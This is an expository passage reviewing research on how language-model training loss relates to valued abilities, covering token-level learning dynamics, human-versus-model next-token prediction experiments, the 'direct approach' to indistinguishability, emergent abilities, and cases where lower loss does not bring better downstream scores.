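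Wang and colleagues compared examples across three random seeds, and the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in each run. This suggests that the order of learning depends much more on the text than on chance. Early and late drops had similar shapes, but the loss dropped early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, roughly following a power law. The distribution of learning times and the shape of one typical drop were enough to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell. The researchers report that learning times are consistent with token frequency, the kind of text and the length of the dependencies involved, so frequency is probably one cause among several.

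*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* found that in runs of OLMo-2, another open model, the loss curves of individual tokens were noisy and varied greatly, with no obvious shared shape. A substantial fraction fitted a power law fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view that single tokens do not follow power laws. The average followed a clean power law only when the researchers combined many tokens. A noisy, gradual decline can resemble either curve, so whether models learn tokens in steps remains open. But an explanation based on frequency requires only that tokens differ widely in how their losses fall, which both studies found.

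Developers can also change the order in which a model learns. Wang and colleagues ranked training samples by how many of their tokens a model learns during a chosen stretch of training, then showed the model more of the high-ranking samples during that stretch. Loss on ordinary test text fell 11% faster. However, they chose samples by when a model could learn them, without considering whether anyone valued the result.

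### When tokens pull in opposite directions

Improving the prediction of one token can make another worse. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that progress slowed abruptly after about five thousand steps. To explain this "loss deceleration", they measured how far the changes on individual tokens cancelled out. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the loss on token $i$ between two points in training, their measure of interference is

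$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}.$$

Suppose some tokens improve by a total of 100 bits while others get worse by 60. The net gain is 40 bits out of 160 bits of change, so $D$ is 0.75. During the slowdown, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cut the net improvement tenfold. Smaller changes on individual tokens cut the net improvement by a further factor of only 1.5. Mircea and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum learning and attribute it to gradients that push the same parameters in opposite directions for different tokens.

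Larger models reached a lower loss before slowing down and improved faster afterwards. On the fitted curves, doubling the training steps after the slowdown lowers the loss by about 0.9% for the smallest model and about 3.6% for OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a model with more parameters has more directions in which its predictions of many tokens can improve together.

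They did not sort the tokens by frequency or importance. But the training update follows the sum of the gradients, so when a common skill and a rare one conflict, the update should usually favor the common one. A model could even lose some of a rare skill it had already learned. When all tokens are weighted equally, a larger model therefore helps rare skills in two ways, by providing more capacity for them and by reducing their conflict with common skills.

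### Common words and rare words

An experiment on vocabulary size produced a trade-off of this kind between words of known frequency. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained models with vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens while holding the data, the computation and the optimiser fixed. Even the smallest vocabulary already had a single token for nearly every common word, so the additions were mostly rare words. The table shows how the losses, in nats, changed between the smallest and the largest vocabulary. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.)

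| Model parameters and training text | The 2,500 most frequent words | The 20,000 rarest words | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million, 10 billion tokens | about 0.1 lower | 11.18 → 13.40 | 3.179 → 3.136 |
| 85 million, 30 billion tokens | 3.845 → 3.742 | 10.20 → 11.79 | 2.991 → 2.941 |
| 450 million, 10 billion tokens | 3.770 → 3.675 | 9.69 → 12.76 | 2.989 → 2.888 |

The columns for frequent and rare words evidently average over distinct words, giving "the" the same weight as the 2,500th word, so both can exceed the loss on all text. In the first row, the typical probability the model gave to a rare word when that word was correct fell from about one in 72,000 to one in 660,000. The overall loss still improved because a small gain on the 2,500 most frequent words, which make up about 75% of the text and contribute about 75% of the total loss, outweighed the ninefold drop in probability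 for rare words.

Average accuracy on downstream tasks also improved. Chung and Kim attribute this to word overlap, since the same 2,500 words make up 72–78% of the text in benchmarks such as ARC, a set of science questions, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. This is evidence against the simplest version of the equal-weights objection, because getting better at common words improved a model's results on these tests, even at the expense of rare words.

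The result may not extend to tasks where success depends on a rare word. Chung and Kim note that earlier work on machine translation found the opposite, that a more uneven distribution of token frequencies made performance worse. They suggest this is because the usual translation score penalises every missing word, and because words common in one language may be rare in the other. Prescribing an unusual drug is more like translation than like a multiple-choice test about everyday objects, because success depends on a rare word.

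Word frequency is also a poor guide to how often a skill is needed. "Not" is among the most common words in English, but predicting it correctly in "this drug is not safe during pregnancy" may take knowledge that hardly any other text requires. A lower average loss on common words could therefore come partly from rare and valuable knowledge, and Chung and Kim's measurements can't separate that from better grammar.

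Increasing the size of Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters lowered the loss on frequent words from 4.48 to 3.38 nats without raising the loss on rare words. This fits the idea that larger models have less interference.

### How common text can teach rare skills

The larger vocabularies hurt rare words, probably because they can give a rare word its own token, which the model has to learn from that word's few appearances. A smaller vocabulary splits the word into pieces that the model has also trained on in other words.

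Skills can share parts in the same way. To calculate a child's dose of a rare drug, a model has to multiply, convert units, read a table and know one fact about the drug. It can practice the first three on recipes, invoices and physics homework, so by the time it encounters the drug, it may need to learn only the fact. The accounting still holds, but $f$ for each part has to include every place where that part is useful, and the whole skill takes less additional training as the model learns the parts.

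Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, show how large this effect can be. They extended the earlier odd-or-even puzzle so that some subtasks built on others. Four simple subtasks each used a different set of four bits from a 64-bit string, and a composite subtask used all sixteen of those bits. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite subtask alone learned it within two billion samples. When the researchers mixed in the four simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned it, usually in fewer than 200 million samples.

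The composite subtask became learnable when mixing in the simple subtasks cut its share of the data from 100% to 20%, which is the reverse of what frequency alone would predict. The network probably learns the four simple answers first and then only has to combine those four bits, instead of finding the right sixteen. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. Networks with two hidden layers, which can compute the simple answers in one layer and combine them in the next, learned the composite subtask much faster than networks with one.

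Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and doubt that real tasks always show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars do not have to train on a broad corpus of text. The task is also unusual because knowing fifteen of the sixteen bits does not help predict the answer, whereas partial knowledge of medicine or programming usually improves a prediction somewhat. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can need broader training, but not how many valued skills do.

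They also tried to build small models that predict only Python code. Removing parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta, and then training what was left on Python took much less data than training a model of the same size from scratch. This is weak evidence that breadth helps, because Llama had surely seen plenty of code already. It is more telling that removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons, or none that the method could find, as one would expect if it used many of the same neurons for code and other text.

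Shared machinery helps a model learn procedures more than isolated facts. A model can't work out the maximum safe dose of a particular drug from arithmetic, so when it learns that fact still depends largely on how often the fact appears in the training text. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has also said that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A worked medical case, for instance, teaches diagnostic reasoning but also rewards the model for remembering the names of the hospital and the patient.

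Karpathy thinks models are so large partly because they are trained to memorise the internet. He thinks developers first need large models to rewrite the training data into a cleaner form. A model as small as GPT-2 could then be very capable, though it might not remember some facts, such as parts of chemistry. This is a conjecture, and it seems to conflict with the parity experiment, in which extra breadth made the difficult skill learnable. But the helpful breadth consisted of just four simpler tasks, each a component of the hard one. If real skills are similar, a model may need broad training mainly because nobody knows in advance which parts of the internet contain the components.

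## Humans and models compared at predicting text

People can follow an argument or remember that a character has died, yet in experiments they are worse at predicting the next token than some very small models. This suggests that valued skills like these don't require a low average loss.

### Guessing the next token

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) describe a website where people guessed the most likely next token at each position in random passages of OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and saw the right token after each guess. The 60 participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's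 parameters, beat every participant.

Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which takes roughly five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. The models could have seen some of the passages in training, but memorisation probably explains little of their lead. GPT-Neo-125M, which was trained on a collection called the Pile, predicted 48.1% of tokens correctly in the Pile's training text and 48.3% in Pile text kept out of training.

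Tokenization explains more of the gap. The players hadn't studied GPT-2's vocabulary, so they could predict a word without knowing whether it would be one token or several. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. It is unclear how much of this was due to tokenization, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know much better than people do. In an earlier neuroscience study that used a podcast transcript, Goldstein and colleagues found a smaller gap, with a group of fifty people scoring 28% and GPT-2 scoring 36%.

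### From comparisons to perplexity

Calculating a loss requires probabilities, but a person's guess shows only which token they think is most likely. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens at every position, so in a second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to compare two tokens at a time. Each of 54 people read prompts of up to 120 tokens and saw two candidates for the next token, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2 small. They then rated the probability that a given candidate was the real one, choosing among eleven values from 1% to 99%.

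Enough comparisons determine a probability. Let $h(x)$ be the probability a person gives to token $x$ after some prompt, and let $y$ be the true token. Since the probabilities add up to one,

$$h(y) = \left(\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the true token is "dog", and a person thinks it is twice as likely as "cat", four times as likely as "cow", and that nothing else is possible. Relative to "dog", the ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 1.75, so the person's probability for "dog" is 1/1.75, or 57%. Comparing the true token with every other token would take some 50,000 comparisons per prompt. The researchers used about ten, sampling the other tokens from GPT-2 small, and divided each ratio by GPT-2's probability of sampling that token to correct for likely tokens appearing more often in the sample.

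A player who knew that one candidate came from a model could look for the one that seemed machine-made. The researchers therefore weighted the rewards so that players would do best by ignoring where the candidates came from and reporting their own ratio.

Human perplexity, as estimated from the 1,640 comparisons, was higher than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Shlegeris and colleagues treat this as reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but they don't claim to have measured it precisely. They pooled the answers as if all participants had the same probabilities in mind. If a cardiologist and a football fan answer different comparisons for the same prompt, their pooled answers may produce a distribution that neither of them holds.

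Errors in the method can also make people look either better or worse at prediction than they are. With so few rival tokens per prompt, the estimator tends to miss unlikely tokens that people overrate, which lowers their estimated loss. In a test on models, this lowered the estimate by at most half a bit. But some players found the scoring confusing, and none could express odds beyond 99 to 1, even against an absurd rival. People who are bad at stating probabilities would therefore get a high perplexity even if they had a good sense of what comes next.

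### Why older estimates disagree

Some people had believed that humans were well ahead. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro gave humans a perplexity of about 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues, which estimated it from people's ratings of sentences, not from their predictions of words. People rated sentences from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human". Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve relating these ratings to the perplexities of the models that wrote the sentences, then extended it to the rating of human text. The best of those models was a small network of an older type, so they had to extrapolate far beyond their data. The figures for humans and GPT-3 also came from different collections of text, though that probably mattered less.

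In Shannon's 1951 experiment, subjects guessed the characters of a text, and he recorded how many attempts each one took. An identical copy of the guesser could reconstruct the text from those numbers alone, so their entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Shannon's lower bound is less secure because it holds only for an ideal guesser, as Liu (2024) points out in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. Liu estimates 4.5 characters per token for GPT-2's tokenizer, so Shannon's bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character correspond to per-token perplexities of about 6.5 and 58.

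This range is too wide to show whether people or models predict better. GPT-Neo-125M has a perplexity of about 29 per token on held-out text from the Pile, and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has a perplexity of about 12. Both fall inside Shannon's range, as did the losses that Scheibner and colleagues measured for their open models at 100 characters of context. Shannon was also trying to measure how predictable English is, using people as stand-ins for an ideal predictor. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) adds that players in his game give their best guess, while language models give probabilities. The experimenter works out the players' probabilities afterwards from the guess counts, so poor calibration doesn't hurt a player's score.

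*Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) uses a version of Shannon's game to compare humans and models more directly. The researchers recruited 184 volunteers to guess characters in sentences from Ukrainian news articles, starting with the first 70 characters visible. They then measured the loss of base models on the same sentences, which came from articles published after the models' training data ended. Players needed to know only the alphabet, so tokenization was no longer an obstacle. Motivation was still a problem, so after removing 30 sessions that looked suspicious, the researchers discarded the worst of the rest.

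| Predictor | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| People, all remaining sessions | 1.83 |
| People, best 50% of sessions | 1.38 |
| People, best 35% | 1.20 |
| People, best 20% | 0.90 |
| People, best 10% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.72 |

Lavreniuk and colleagues chose 1.20 as their human estimate, close to the 1.22 that an earlier, larger experiment found for English. Both figures are well above the 0.7 that Branwen took as the human level. Even the smallest Gemma model did better than the human participants, but the human figures depend heavily on how many sessions the researchers discard. The top tenth of sessions seem to beat every model, probably because selecting the best of many short sessions also selects the luckiest.

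The comparison has other flaws. The models saw capitals and punctuation, which the researchers had removed for the players. The human figure is an upper bound that overstates the players' uncertainty, because it ignores how a player's confidence varies from sentence to sentence. These flaws could explain part of the billion-parameter model's lead, though only a large error would close the gap between 1.20 and 0.72.

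### Whether the contest was fair

Critics of the token experiments argued that people and models had done different tasks. The model receives tokens directly, while a person has to read a screen and turn a hunch into a deliberate choice. The people in the experiments also had a few hours of practice at most, while Go champions train for years before they are compared with a machine. One critic also argued that the brain learns language largely by predicting it, so its unconscious predictions must be much better than the guesses people made in the game.

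The fairness of the contest matters little to someone who only wants to know what a model can do. But if the point about unconscious prediction is right, people are good at both prediction and the tasks they value, so they are no longer an example of doing those tasks well while predicting poorly.

People read predictable words faster, so reading speed can test their predictions without asking them to guess. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that compare reading times with models' predictions. In early studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From around 2022 the relationship reversed, because words were more predictable to the newer models than to readers. Reading times measure prediction only indirectly, but the reversal is evidence against the idea that people predict text extremely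 well and the guessing games failed to show it.

Oh and Linzen attribute the models' lead to their memory of the training data and of the current text. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", while many readers never knew the answer or have forgotten it. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model can also retrieve a name from thousands of words earlier in the current text. The evidence is preliminary and mostly correlational, but one analysis found that proper names were much more predictable to models than to readers, and that the difference was greater for larger models.

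Both kinds of memory help with some valued tasks, such as prescribing drugs. But a predictor can greatly reduce its average loss per token by predicting names, stock phrases and repeated passages more accurately, without getting better at noticing a missing step in a proof.

GPT-2 predicted web text better than the participants in the comparison experiment, yet people write much more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to spread its probability correctly over all the plausible ones, so it must use capacity on features that don't affect coherence. In 2022 some people also still outperformed language models on MATH, a set of competition problems. A model can therefore have a lower average loss than a person without being as good at the tasks people value. However, people and language models are very different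 predictors, so the loss could still be a good guide when comparing two similar models.

### From a loss gap to a length of text

Human predictors' loss is therefore a poor threshold for human-level ability. The entropy floor is a better candidate, since a model that reached it would write text nobody could distinguish from human text. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, ask how close to the floor a model must come. Their method, which the research organisation Epoch AI calls the "direct approach", converts the gap between a model's loss and the floor into the length of text needed to tell the model from a human.

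Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and starts with even odds on whether a human or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the probability each would give to every token. If a human would be twice as likely as the model to write the next word, the odds of a human author double. On human text, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of $D$ per token, where $D$ is the KL divergence, the model's excess loss in nats. To reach confidence $\gamma$, the judge therefore needs about

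$$k \approx \frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

tokens. For 99% confidence the logarithm is $\ln 99$, or 4.6, so a gap of 0.01 nats per token takes about 460 tokens, or roughly 390 words. Halving the gap doubles the length. This is an average, and in any one text the odds wander up and down before they settle.

Human judges need more text than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu model this with a "slowdown" factor, which measures how much more slowly a person updates. A judge ten times slower than ideal would need 4,600 tokens instead of 460. They had no measurement of the factor, so they polled colleagues, whose answers implied a range from about 10 to 290. Liu roughly estimated it at 5 to 14, using an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60–70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. Liu's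 estimate depends on a guess at the bots' loss.

To connect this with ability, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's chess from another grandmaster's, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, because most games end before then. Similarly, *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes a model whose papers are so good that a judge must read several to tell it from a talented scientist. Competence doesn't imply indistinguishability, since a program can play superb Go in an obviously inhuman style. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the computation needed for a skill, provided that the loss keeps falling as past trends predict.

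A small error in the fitted estimate of the floor would also greatly change the result. If the true floor is 0.05 nats lower than the fitted one, a gap estimated at 0.01 nats is really 0.06, and the ideal judge needs only 77 tokens.

### Differences that matter and differences that don't

An ideal judge uses every difference, including ones that no reader cares about. A model might use slightly too many commas, or write "big" where people would more often write "large". Such habits could account for the whole gap of 0.01 nats, and the judge would detect them after 460 tokens even if the model's medical advice were flawless. The method would then understate the model's useful ability. The standard can also be very demanding. Liu estimated that making a GPT model's scientific papers pass as human through scaling up alone would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, and concluded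 that human-level AI would almost certainly arrive some other way.

A model with the same gap can also fail badly. Suppose that at every position a model gives 1% of its probability to tokens that no competent person would write there, and otherwise matches human writers exactly. Its excess loss is $-\ln 0.99$, which is again 0.01 nats per token. If those tokens are bugs, 95% of its 300-token programs will contain at least one. This barely affects the training loss, which is computed on human text, where the bugs don't occur. A judge reading the model's own programs would see a bug after about 100 tokens on average, well before the 460 the formula gives. Barnett and Besiroglu give a separate formula for text the model wrote, but it requires the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which the training loss doesn't measure.

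A model that nobody could distinguish from a scientist might still be useless as one. A perfect predictor completing a paper would fill in realistic results that no experiment had produced. If nobody can distinguish a model's proofs or chess games from an expert's, that is stronger evidence of competence, because a judge can check every step on the page.

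## When the average loss predicts task scores and when it does not

To find out what a lower loss has improved, developers usually give the model a test and count the right answers. They rarely ask a judge to compare texts. The test score depends on the probability the model gives to each correct answer. The average loss can fall without raising that probability, and even when the probability rises, the score may stay the same.

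### From average loss to score

A model's probability of writing the answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = e^{-\ell(y \mid x)},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss summed over the tokens of the answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give two reasons why this loss need not follow the pretraining average. Some documents are harder to predict than others, and the training text may contain nothing that resembles the question.

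In an answer of 1,000 tokens, 20 might be critical, while the other 980 can vary without harm. A model that gives each critical token a probability of 0.95 gets all 20 right 36% of the time, because $0.95^{20}$ is 0.36. At 0.99, it succeeds 82% of the time. This improvement lowers the loss by 0.041 nats on each critical token, or 0.82 nats in total, but it lowers the average over all 1,000 tokens by only about 0.0008 nats. If the model had instead reduced the total loss on the other 980 tokens by ten times as much, its success rate would have stayed at 36%.

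This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but in real tests they often cluster on the hard questions. Suppose a model gets every critical token right in 95% of its answers and every one wrong in the rest. Its accuracy per critical token is also 95%, but it succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. The score therefore depends on how mistakes are spread across answers, as well as on the average over critical tokens.

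A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong option 0.01. After more training, it gives them 0.04 and 0.05. Its loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69 nats, but it now gets the question wrong.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five families of models with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, the log-probability of the correct answer rose reliably with training computation (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the answer options reduced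 the share of questions above that correlation to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks followed the same pattern, so forecasting multiple-choice scores requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

### Why abilities seem to appear suddenly

The table extends the 20-token example to weaker models and supports janus's point that smooth gains on single tokens can produce sudden success on a whole task.

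| Probability of each critical token | Critical tokens right, on average | Answers with all 20 right | Share of the average loss, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0139 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% | 0.0045 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% | 0.0021 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% | 0.0010 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% | 0.0002 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 lowers the average loss by 0.0094 nats but barely changes the success rate on whole answers. Going from 0.80 to 0.99 lowers the loss by less than half as much but raises the success rate from about 1% to 82%.

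In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues had described a number of "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that small models lack and large ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is negative. The chance of getting $L$ tokens right in a row is then about

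$$e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}.$$

For a large $L$, this stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply. But the number of wrong tokens, which is about $L$ times the error rate per token, falls gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only an exact answer counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens of the same outputs needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. They also generated extra test questions and found that even the smallest models gave exactly right answers more often than chance. The earlier tests had too few questions to detect such low success rates.

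They then turned to BIG-Bench, where other researchers had already identified abilities that seemed to emerge. More than 92% of these cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match or multiple choice. On some of the multiple-choice tasks, jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

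Part of this evidence depends on the threshold chosen for a jump. BIG-Bench tasks were screened using an emergence score, which is the total gain across model sizes divided by a typical step between neighbouring sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 8.5, which is below the threshold, though most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table, for which it considers the choice of metric an inadequate explanation of the jumps.

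A more basic problem with calling the jumps a mirage is that people often want to measure exact correctness on these tasks. A program with one fatal line doesn't run, and a patient gets no benefit from a dose with most of its digits right. The jump in usefulness is therefore real, though smooth measures are valuable because developers can use them to anticipate it.

Du and colleagues argued that some jumps remain when the measure changes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved during training. On eight of their twelve tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to improve. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school-level math word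 problems), and a Chinese counterpart of each.

The exam questions are the stronger part of this evidence. A model answers them by picking one of four letters, so a long chain of critical tokens in the output can't explain the flat stretch. Du and colleagues also replotted the results using the probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, and the turning point was still there. They didn't do this for the word problems, where the model writes out a solution in steps and one wrong number can make the answer wrong. Given the table above, we would expect a flat stretch followed by a rise on those problems. All four thresholds were strikingly close, but they come from only two kinds of test in two languages, and one of the Chinese tests is a translation.

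Du and colleagues also objected to the Brier score as evidence of smooth progress, because a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test, a model that always gives the first option 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better). They suspect that LaMDA's smooth gains were mostly of this kind, and that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, but they can't be sure because they had to infer how the published scores were normalised.

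Later experiments have found sudden changes that don't seem to come from how answers were scored. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained addition models that differed only in random seed and measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer. This measure changes continuously if the token losses do, yet the models still fell into two clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jumped together. Both studies used small models, and their results fit the abrupt learning that Michaud and colleagues saw in their odd-or-even puzzles. Neither shows how often a large model learns a valued skill this way.

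New evidence also suggests that models can improve gradually before their scores show it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave models varying amounts of help with benchmark questions. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. By fitting one curve to both help and model size, the researchers could forecast unaided scores from models whose own unaided scores were near zero. A curve fitted only to unaided scores gave forecasts that were too high. The metric therefore seems to explain many sudden jumps in scores, probably including most of those on long answers, but this doesn't show that every skill improves smoothly.

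### Models with equal loss and equal scores

A loss threshold is useful only if models with the same loss have the same abilities. Du and colleagues' main finding was that they do. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points for the 1.5-, 6- and 32-billion-parameter models fell on one curve for each test. On TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, a medium-sized model and a large one had indistinguishable scores once both had reached a loss of about 2.0. The correlation between loss and score was −0.994 on TriviaQA and −0.874 on GSM8K.

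A high correlation within one training run would be weak evidence, since almost everything about a model improves during training. The agreement between model sizes is better evidence, because a small model needs more text than a large one to reach the same loss. Du and colleagues checked this with 28 more models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and the points again largely fell on the same curves. When they plotted scores against computation instead, models of different sizes followed different curves on most tests.

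Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia and in Meta's first LLaMA models, using published results for the latter. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss during roughly the first tenth of its training. They suggested that smoothing in the published graphs might be the cause but could not check. All these comparisons are between models of similar design, and within each family the developers used the same tokenizer and essentially the same text. Du and colleagues say that loss values from different corpora aren't directly comparable, so the 2.2 figure applies only to their own models.

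Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, turned the relationship into a forecast. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, then fitted the average error on a set of tests as a function of the loss $L$:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}.$$

The constants $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the data. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows, so each reduction of 0.1 nats removes more error than the last. This is a modest, measurable version of Branwen's claim that the last bits are worth the most, though it covers only the range of losses these models reached.

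Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, using smaller models that took a twentieth of the computation. They also made predictions for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual amount for its size. Developers often train small models for that long because small models are cheaper to run.

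The choice of tests makes this success less relevant to rare and difficult skills. Gadre and colleagues began with 46 tests and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored ten points above chance. That rule excludes tasks on which small models do little better than chance. They also found scores on single tests harder to predict than the average across all 17, and they claim the relationship between loss and scores only for models trained on the same data.

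These models were small even for 2024, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reached a similar result with newer training methods. It compared several ways of getting more out of a limited supply of text. The researchers plotted each run's mean accuracy on five tests, including LAMBADA and reading-comprehension questions, against its loss on text kept out of training. Runs with every method and at every size fell on one curve.

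On GSM8K, TriviaQA and a set of programming problems, however, the smaller models' accuracy was near chance, so they measured how well each model predicted the reference answer, in bits per byte. That measure also followed a single curve, which suggests that average loss predicts the probability a model gives to a correct answer. But the 20-token example suggests that this probability may not predict whether the model writes a working program.

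### Equal or lower loss with worse results

Translation is one of the clearest cases of that later step going wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on web text in one or two languages, then trained copies further on sentences paired with their translations. On the translation data, they measured the cross-entropy loss and the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences in the model's translation also occur in a human one.

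When half the pretraining text was English and half was the other language in the translation pair, more pretraining improved both the loss and the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality. But when models were pretrained on English alone and then trained on a fairly small set of English–French pairs (42 or 210 million tokens), the BLEU score began to fluctuate or fall beyond a certain amount of pretraining, while the loss kept improving along its usual curve. A developer who watched only the loss could have kept paying for pretraining that made the translations worse. Two other measures of translation quality showed the same problem.

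The loss in this experiment was the loss on the translations themselves, so even a loss measured on the right task can fail to predict scores. One likely reason is that the loss is computed with the correct preceding words supplied (teacher forcing), while BLEU is computed on a translation the model has written alone, mistakes included. Isik and colleagues attribute the problem to a poor match between pretraining text and task, but they didn't establish the cause. A poor match was not enough to produce the problem, since English–German scores rose steadily even after pretraining on only French or only Romanian. With the full set of 21 billion tokens of English–French pairs, pretraining made hardly any difference, so the loss and the scores had little room to diverge.

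Models with equal pre-training losses can also perform differently after further training. Researchers usually cite *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, by Hong Liu and colleagues, for this. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises the study as showing that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on downstream tasks. Du and colleagues respond that the study's theory applies only to models close to the lowest loss they could reach, and that large language models usually stop training far above it. They add that the study concerns models after further training on a task, while their own tests used prompts alone.

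*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) weakens the first part of that answer because it finds similar discrepancies in ordinary small language models. Weight decay is a setting that keeps shrinking a model's parameters during training. The researchers varied it in five groups of models, then trained every model further on worked reasoning problems. The groups they single out contain models with half a billion or one billion parameters. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better reasoning after the further training. However, in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse, and in a slightly different set of three, some models with similar losses reached different accuracies. The weight decay that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best final model. Models within each group had the same architecture and training text, so the conditions that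 made loss a good guide for prompted models did not guarantee that it would be a good guide after post-training.

A difference in shape can also leave the network with the lower loss no more capable than the other. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers. Both had about 3.2 billion parameters by a standard estimate (12 × width² × layers), and both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The model with the lower training loss did not do better on downstream tests. The paper also compared a conventional design with the researchers' own, called Keel. At one learning rate, the conventional model had a slightly lower loss but Keel scored better on the tests. The researchers had an interest in that second result because it favours their design, but their conclusion that developers should run downstream tests throughout pretraining is sensible.

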